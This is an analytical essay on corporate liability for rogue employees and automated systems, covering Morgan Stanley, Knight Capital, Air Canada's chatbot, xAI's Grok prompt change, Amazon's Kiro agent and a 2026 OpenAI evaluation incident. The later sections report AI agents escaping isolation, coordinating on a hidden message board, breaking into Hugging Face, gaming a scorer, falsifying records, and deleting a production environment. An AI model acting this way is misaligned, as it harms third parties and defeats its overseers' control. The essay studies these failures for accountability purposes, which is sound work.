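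Loretta Lynch, the federal prosecutor in Brooklyn whose office handled the case, explained the decision to Turteltaub (2013) in *Breaking trust*. "Every company says its bad actors are 'rogues,'" she said, but at Morgan Stanley "we could see it". The bank could prove that staff had used its controls before anything came to light. It had the results of its research on Yongye, Peterson's certifications in his personnel file, and e-mails in which he lied to colleagues about the buyer. By contrast, UBS had a review declaring its controls repaired but little evidence that anybody had tested the repairs.

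Lynch's other example better shows how much the earlier controls counted. The manager of Ralph Lauren's subsidiary in Argentina had paid customs officials roughly $580,000 in bribes over five years. Ralph Lauren discovered this itself, reported it within two weeks and co-operated fully, but during those five years it had no anti-corruption programme or training. Prosecutors agreed not to prosecute only on conditions. The company had to carry out reforms for two years, pay a penalty of $882,000 and give up another $700,000 in gains and interest to the SEC. Since both companies confessed and co-operated, the main difference was what they had done beforehand. The comparison is imperfect because Ralph Lauren had paid the bribes with its own money, against fictitious invoices. The difference in money was also small for companies of this size.

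The case for Morgan Stanley has not faced the scrutiny that the banks in the trading scandals did. Peterson pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the description of the controls, and no official inquiry looked for gaps in them. Lynch said that prosecutors had described the programme at length to answer complaints that companies never learned how much their compliance work counted, so the charging document was partly meant to encourage other firms. According to the JD Supra commentary, supervisors who learned of Peterson's arrangements warned him that he was breaking the law and told him to drop the deals, but he ignored them. If so, somebody should have checked that he obeyed. Prosecutors, however, charged that he acted without his superiors' knowledge or consent.

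### What seven training sessions prove

Peterson became the best-known critic of the programme he had evaded. He told Chen and Soltes, for *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), that an employee training by teleconference could announce his name, let somebody tick the box, and then quietly hang up or put the phone aside and do other work. He accused the government of "lying to the public" about a programme that "wasn't getting into people's heads".

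Peterson had an obvious reason to say this, and since he hid a shell company for years, he presumably understood that the bank would object. But others make the same general criticism. Hui Chen, who advised the Department of Justice on compliance programmes from 2015 to 2017, found that companies often reported how many times they had trained a wrongdoer on the subject of the wrongdoing, apparently without noticing that this cast doubt on the training. Chen and Soltes argue that completion rates measure neither the quality of a course nor what people do afterwards, and that a signed code of conduct may give grounds for dismissal without changing behaviour. A company should instead test whether employees understand more after the course than before it, or have someone call its hotline to check that it works.

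*'Cadillac Compliance' Breakdown*, by Todd Haugh, a professor of business law and ethics, goes further and suggests that Morgan Stanley's programme may have encouraged the crime. Haugh argues that a compliance programme run like a police force loses legitimacy with employees, who then find it easier to excuse their own misconduct. Peterson was angry partly because the bank had made him give up an earlier property investment. Haugh also cites employees who said there had been "very little" FCPA compliance before the investigation. Their account is weak support for such a strong conclusion, since it comes from a television network's report on Peterson's side of the story. It is also hard to reconcile with Haugh's claim that the programme was more aggressive than usual at the time. If the employees were right, though, the prosecutors described the programme too generously.

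The training records are good evidence that Peterson acted without the bank's authority. After seven sessions and a specific warning about Yongye, he could not plausibly say that the bank had allowed him to reward Yongye's executive. The records prove little about how well the bank guarded against bribery, and the evidence about its other controls is mixed. The approval rules for payments were badly suited to catching a bribe made by selling something at a low price, because the money in that deal came into Morgan Stanley. But the finder's fee was a payment out of the bank, and nobody stopped it.

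The compliance staff do not seem to have discovered the scheme either. According to PERE's *Heart of darkness* (2012), a property-investment magazine report, colleagues first became suspicious in September 2008, two and a half years after the sale, when Peterson was missing during a visit by Sonny Kalsi, the co-head of the global business. Later that month, Kalsi learned that the Yongye executive might have had an improper role in a deal and started an internal investigation. A separate review of the bank's Asian strategy also found irregularities. The investigation covered more than 7.4 million pages and cost about $30 million. Morgan Stanley put Kalsi on leave while it considered whether he had failed to supervise Peterson, and later cleared him. One investment manager told PERE that off-the-books deals can continue indefinitely if somebody is making money on them.

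The decision not to charge the bank is therefore better evidence that Morgan Stanley had made a serious effort than that nothing could have stopped Peterson. That effort may be enough for a prosecutor deciding whether to charge a company, but a regulator judging the controls themselves could reasonably have asked why the scheme lasted so long. In *Statement of Reasons Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 3553(c)(2)*, the sentencing judge, Weinstein (2012), gave Peterson nine months in prison, when the guidelines suggested at least 57, and treated the bank as a possible recipient of compensation, which it waived.

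### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the stock exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send five child orders for 200 shares each and then stop. Knight's losses came from a piece of old code that no longer stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

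The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter added up completed trades and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

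The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a trading programme for retail investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to let its customers take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old Power Peg code on every server. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

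The first warnings arrived at about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS began to process orders for pre-market trading. By 9.30, when the market opened, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Anyone who did read one would have had to know that Power Peg was supposed to be gone to understand the problem. But Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the problem before the market opened, about twice as long as the disaster lasted. Nobody at Knight asked for an explanation, whereas people at the banks had noticed warnings and accepted a liar's explanation.

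Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order. In about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

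Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. The trades went into the 33 Account, where Knight put trades it could not match to a customer's order, much as Barings had used error accounts. Unlike Kerviel's desk, the account had a gross limit, set at $2 million, but no computer enforced it. The monitoring system did not display limits or send alerts, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

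Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. With a clear instruction about when to disconnect a faulty system, the team could have limited the loss without understanding its cause.

### The market access rule

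The SEC had adopted a rule for this sort of risk in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. It had been fully in force for eight months when SMARS failed. The SEC (2013) enforced it for the first time in this case.

A broker must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its access to the market. Some of them have to work before an order leaves the firm. Knight's main monitoring system worked only afterwards, so it could show staff what the firm had already bought but could not block the next order. The SEC found failures under each of the rule's main requirements:

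| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Limits that stop new orders when a customer or the firm reaches a set amount of credit or capital | Position limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked orders |
| Checks that stop orders of the wrong price or size, and duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what came out |
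| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document that left out one important trading desk until July 2012 |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply with the rule | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The chief executive's certificate contained an honest drafting mistake, but Knight's reviews had a more serious fault. In its first assessment, Knight mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked as intended, which staff could do without asking which controls were missing. Some staff disagreed about whether the later reviews required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. The criticism of Morgan Stanley's training applies more strongly to Knight's reviews,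 because the SEC could identify the missing controls and show what their absence had cost.

Knight had also received a recent warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders too.

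### Liability without a wrongdoer

Nobody at Knight had decided to make these trades, so in a sense they were all unauthorised. Nobody had hidden them either, and senior staff could watch them on a screen. The only question left was prevention. The market access rule imposes a duty of control and is almost entirely about prevention, so the SEC did not need to find a wrongdoer. It criticised Knight for having no written procedure that required a second person to check the technician's file copying, and did not treat the technician's slip itself as the offence. It thought that either this simple check or monitoring the 97 e-mails could have prevented the whole event.

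The order says that Knight broke the rules "willfully", which in American securities law means only that a person knows what he is doing, even if he does not know that it breaks a rule. Knight knew that it was sending orders to the market through SMARS with the controls it had. The SEC also found that Knight had broken rules on short selling, even though no person had chosen to sell short. Those rules require a broker to label short sales and to have reasonable grounds to believe that it can borrow the shares, and SMARS had sent many short sales without either step.

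Under this rule, it would have been a poor defence for Knight to say that nobody foresaw the revival of code abandoned nine years earlier, because an automatic cap on orders works whatever caused the excess. Control duties for AI developers could likewise require limits that work whatever the cause of a failure. The rule does not make a broker liable for every error, however. It requires reasonable design, so a broker that had checked its installation, compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it and set a firm-wide cap might suffer a costly error without breaking the rule.

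Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, less than 3 per cent of its loss. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls, and could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's approval. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and some other traders bought or sold at worse prices as a result. The penalty went to the US Treasury, and the order did not compensate those traders.

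## Air Canada, xAI and Amazon: blaming the chatbot, an employee or the user

Knight Capital had no rogue employee to blame for its faulty program. Three companies that later had trouble with chatbots or AI agents each offered a different defence. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot told a customer. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Amazon blamed "user error" by people working with its AI coding tool. The losses were tiny compared with those at the banks, but a firm could use the same arguments after a much larger accident.

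### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for a partial refund. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer stated. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

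Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That widely quoted phrase is his interpretation of the argument, which the airline never explained. Taken literally, the argument was broader than an autonomy defence, because it would also have protected Air Canada when a human employee gave a customer the wrong advice.

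Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. This avoided the difficulty that vicarious liability needs a wrong by another person, because the chatbot's answer counted as the airline's own statement. He then applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which has five requirements:

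| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy |
| Air Canada was negligent | It did not take reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
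| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The finding of negligence has the least support. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not discuss how the company had tested it. He relied mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough. A company with good records of testing and correcting its chatbot might have defended itself better, just as Morgan Stanley's compliance records helped it with prosecutors.

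The chatbot may not have had much autonomy either. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it could have been repeating a prepared answer. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, called the decision an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He decided the case on written evidence without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but courts do not have to follow the tribunal's reasoning. Business Law Today acknowledged that this was "not a court decision" but saw it as a helpful reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. In a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial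 analysis and expected many similar cases. The decision is weak authority, but Rivers needed only ordinary negligence law to reject the airline's argument, and California has since passed a statute against the autonomy defence.

### xAI and the change to Grok's instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when their questions had nothing to do with it. xAI published an explanation the next day. According to the text in VentureBeat, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user asks a question. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its "internal policies and core values".

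Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implied that an employee had made the unreviewed change.

xAI was not using the autonomy defence, since on its account Grok had followed its instructions and the person who wrote them was the rogue actor. Its statement resembles the banks' early announcements, with even less evidence about the culprit. Société Générale could at least point to Kerviel's admissions within days. xAI had investigated the matter itself, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Without knowing who made the change,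 outsiders could not tell whether a junior employee had acted alone or somebody senior had asked for it.

Even if the change was unauthorised, xAI had to explain why its controls did not prevent it. Unlike Knight, which did not require a second person to check an installation, xAI had a review rule, but its systems apparently let somebody change the live prompt without following it. Another unauthorised change in May was foreseeable, because xAI had already blamed one for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

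xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and invited the public to comment on every change. Newsday reported that the published instructions told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media". Publication lets outsiders judge the instructions that xAI has approved. It helps less against a rogue employee, who could change the live prompt and leave the public copy as it was. Compulsory review is a better protection, provided that the software enforces it. Neither measure prevents a company from deliberately giving its chatbot a political slant. A critic quoted by Newsday was worried about this broader problem, saying that the people in charge of such systems could easily manipulate "the version of truth" they present.

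### Amazon and the coding agent

In December 2025, customers in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage had lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that AI agents had contributed to at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

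Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". AWS added in a statement to the trade magazine CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it differently (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

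Amazon's argument was thus nearly the opposite of the autonomy defence. Amazon had a commercial reason to make it because, as GeekWire observed, it sells these agents to AWS customers and would not want those customers to think the agents cause outages. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing which part of its business had the problem.

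The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In both, an AI tool was involved and someone had overly broad permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the live systems customers use. Firms should be free to improve their controls without admitting fault, but these particular changes suggest that the problem was wider than one engineer's mistake.

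Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But an ordinary tool deletes only what someone tells it to, while Kiro, if the newspaper's sources were right, decided on its own to delete the environment. Anyone who gives a tool like Kiro broad permissions should expect it to use them in ways nobody specifically requested.

Calling the outage "user error" makes little difference to who was responsible, because the user was an Amazon engineer working with an Amazon product on an Amazon system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company had also encouraged the use of AI tools, setting a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracking adoption closely. The label would matter much more if an outside business had bought Kiro and suffered a similar loss, because Amazon could then use it to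 argue that the customer should bear the loss.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) draws on Financial Times and CNBC reports about internal documents. An early version of one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting about them. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

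Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the failures involved such tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its explanation. It was more candid about its controls, conceding that its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have".

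### The moral crumple zone

Amazon's emphasis on the user fits a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), before AI agents were common. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly take the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

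One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The pilots made mistakes, but they had little time to understand a confusing series of alarms, and two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

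Elish does not think that moral crumple zones form after every accident. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident, which is also when the banks made their least reliable claims about rogue traders.

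The idea only partly fits the Air Canada case. The airline tried to distance itself from the chatbot and had already admitted that the answer was misleading, so it was hardly protecting the technology's reputation. But it also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page. The tribunal rejected that argument, which would have made a customer with no control over the chatbot pay for its error.

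The xAI case is a poor fit because, if the company's account is true, the person it blamed had complete control over the change and Grok did as instructed. That person would then deserve blame, though xAI could still be at fault for weak controls. Investigators found the same division of responsibility at the banks.

Amazon's first statement fits best, because it blamed the user and cleared the AI. But the engineers had apparently chosen to let Kiro make the changes, so they had more control than the pilots of Flight 447. The engineer's share of the blame depends partly on whether he or she knew how broad the permissions were, which Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" leaves unclear.

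Amazon's security staff have since made an argument close to Elish's. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that people who have to approve every action will start approving them by reflex, which shifts liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". AWS recommends fixed limits outside the agent's control, and human approval only for actions that could do serious damage, such as changing important production data.

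Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, was equally sceptical of constant human approval in an interview covered by The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He said an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixed on deleting and recreating it, and if told that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do so. Brandwine was not discussing the December outage, but his example closely resembles the Financial Times' account of it and weakens Amazon's claim that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

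Brandwine still held that whoever deploys an agent is responsible if it causes an outage. Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so its logs record that an agent acted for a particular employee. This helps investigators separate the agent's actions from the employee's, but it does not prove that the employee could have controlled the agent. Blaming the employee is fair only if the firm provided an agent whose powers the employee could understand and limit.

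Some of those limits are practical. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in Kiro's own service. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines, so it cannot delete anything in them even if the engineer on duty stops paying attention. An engineer decides what to do about its findings. Almost 97 per cent of its tool calls only read information, so the team can restrict the rest without losing most of the benefit. These restrictions resemble the separation between a bank's front and back offices. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, also recommends access controls and segregation of duties for agents.

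## OpenAI, 2026: the intrusion into Hugging Face and the warnings before it

OpenAI's accident was far more serious than Amazon's or Air Canada's. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations got past their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They copied source code, login credentials and some other private data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, but staff had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission more than six weeks earlier. Staff decided in late June not to stop the evaluation, and restarted testing in July after a serious internal break-in.

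### The first announcement

OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) described "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test. It called its findings preliminary and did not claim the intrusion had been impossible to prevent. It mentioned no earlier warnings, perhaps because it had not yet connected them.

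OpenAI also said it ran such tests in a "highly isolated environment". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, disputed this in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). She said the environment was not truly sealed off, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software.

The announcement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity "internally". An alert on 19 July led the team to the agents, but by then they were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion into its systems and had announced it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them.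 The companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same attack.

According to Booth, no law required OpenAI to disclose any of this. California and New York require large AI developers to report safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing it the day after making the connection, but it could hardly have kept the secret for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence.

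Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. At a media event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published on 26 August.

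### What OpenAI's staff knew

The technical report by OpenAI describes events from the first sightings in May to the last shutdown at the end of July:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no decision to stop or escalate |
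| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to agents in the evaluation, which were using a message board | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI describes no new finding | Staff resumed the evaluations |
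| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents and then to Hugging Face | They stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | Staff found that they had not yet shut down every copy of the models involved | They shut down the last known copy on 29 July |

The sighting in May was perhaps the most valuable warning. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but since 12 May they had been leaving one another notes on a shared internal service. OpenAI has not explained what the team that noticed this did next or whom it told. OpenAI was training several new research models in May and June, including the one that later led the intrusion, and it found afterwards that training had rewarded some of the agents' rule-breaking. A response in May might have changed how that model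 behaved, while by July responders could only try to contain it.

On 27 June, the responders knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. OpenAI does not say why the responders let the run continue. They may have thought the test was working normally, since a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. They did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the day before, which nobody discovered for another eight days.

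The discovery on 5 July was partly luck. The agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working, and responders found evidence of the break-in while restoring it. They quickly blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The on-call staff had known about the message board for eight days, and another team had seen it almost six weeks earlier, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about it or understand its importance. The responders therefore treated the break-in mainly as a software flaw, when they also had to deal with agents that kept looking for flaws. Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but by the end of 8 July the agents had set up another one and reached the internet again.

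OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published with the technical report, promises clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it. That suggests nobody was clearly responsible for the decision in July.

The shutdown was also incomplete at first. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. OpenAI stopped the last training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another copy from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. These delays suggest that OpenAI had no complete list of where its models were running. They did not prolong the intrusion, because OpenAI had already stopped the evaluation.

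### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI attributed the incident to misaligned behaviour (models acting against their developers' intentions) in "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it identified were impossible tasks in the test, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goals. OpenAI had chosen or could have known about all of these.

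The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the main research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. OpenAI staff had seen the unauthorised messages in May.

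OpenAI can fairly say that few people would have predicted the scale of the result. About 1,200 agents used the new message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. But a company can still be careless about agents it has already caught breaking out, even if it could not reasonably have predicted a coordinated attack of this size.

The word "rare" is also doubtful. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. The remark is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits the events of May and June. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, outside researchers and affected companies had disclosed at least a dozen more security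 incidents involving OpenAI.

OpenAI's admissions about the warnings are more useful than its remark about bad luck, although they are not quite consistent. In its technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a post published the same day it says that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failing. The post also says that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early signs contributed to the incident, which would interest anyone who sued the company.

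Both documents qualify the admission with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight". That is fair for the sighting in May, when a few odd notes may have looked harmless. It is less convincing for 27 June, when staff considered stopping the run and decided against it, and even less convincing for 7 July, two days after they found a serious break-in.

### Safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse to attempt a break-in. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because software that only watches an agent need not affect its score.

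OpenAI already had such software, which checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons about what to do, for signs of misconduct. It covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The employee who spoke to Booth said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, the agents often described their plans openly. In one passage of reasoning that OpenAI published, an agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because the attack might help with the goal.

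The agents tried to falsify records of their work, but outside reviewers found that they were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring system and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Much of the evidence was also in text that OpenAI had the means to check. So although OpenAI has a good argument that the agents acted without authority, it has a poor one that they hid their actions from the company.

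Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The argument about authority is therefore incomplete, because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI expressly told the agents to stay inside the test environment or assumed they would.

### What the outside reviewers were not asked to examine

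OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to review the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI.

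OpenAI first said, in July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. But the reviewers found that the agents had worked out a general way to produce the required answers within hours of discovering one another, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's August post also describes agents that already had answers but anticipated that the scorer would reject them.

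But the agreement with OpenAI limited the review to what the agents did and why. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what it excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident
- whether its planned repairs would be effective

OpenAI also set the period under review, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The reviewers therefore did not investigate the sighting in May or the advice of 27 June. The period began on the day of the restart, but the agreement did not cover the decision to restart. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

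OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. It also suggested changes, some of which led the reviewers to edit the emphasis and tone. The reviewers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they noted. The arrangement may have been sensible for a first study of the agents' behaviour, but it could not show whether OpenAI had managed the risk properly. Before the review appeared, METR itself had called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, The Decoder reported.

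The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key technical findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist its lawyers. The public account of who ignored or misunderstood each warning therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. That account is persuasive where it embarrasses OpenAI and least helpful where it leaves out why a decision was made or who made it.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

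Nguyen and colleagues argue that the usual description of the incident helps OpenAI. They object to "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" because, in their view, a model's actions result from human decisions, not any intent of its own. Investigators who begin by asking why the models misbehaved, they write, "risk building the company's defense for it". They recommend looking for "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards. They count 64 days between the first sighting and the last shutdown.

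OpenAI repeatedly called the agents' behaviour misaligned, so the criticism applies to its own language. Journalists called the agents rogue, for instance in the WNYC headline about "models gone rogue", but OpenAI's July statement and August publications do not call them that.

The timeline supports the main argument, although Nguyen and colleagues overstate parts of it. They mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their account of the June alert, but the reviewers counted these on the new message board after 8 July. They say someone overrode the June alert, but responders investigated and misjudged it. Their 64-day period also includes more than a week after OpenAI stopped the evaluation.

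They also write that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. This is true if control includes switching the agents off, which OpenAI could have done at any point. It is less clear that OpenAI could have contained them while they were running, since the repairs of 5 and 6 July held for less than two days. But if a firm cannot reliably contain its agents, it has a stronger reason to switch them off when they first break out.

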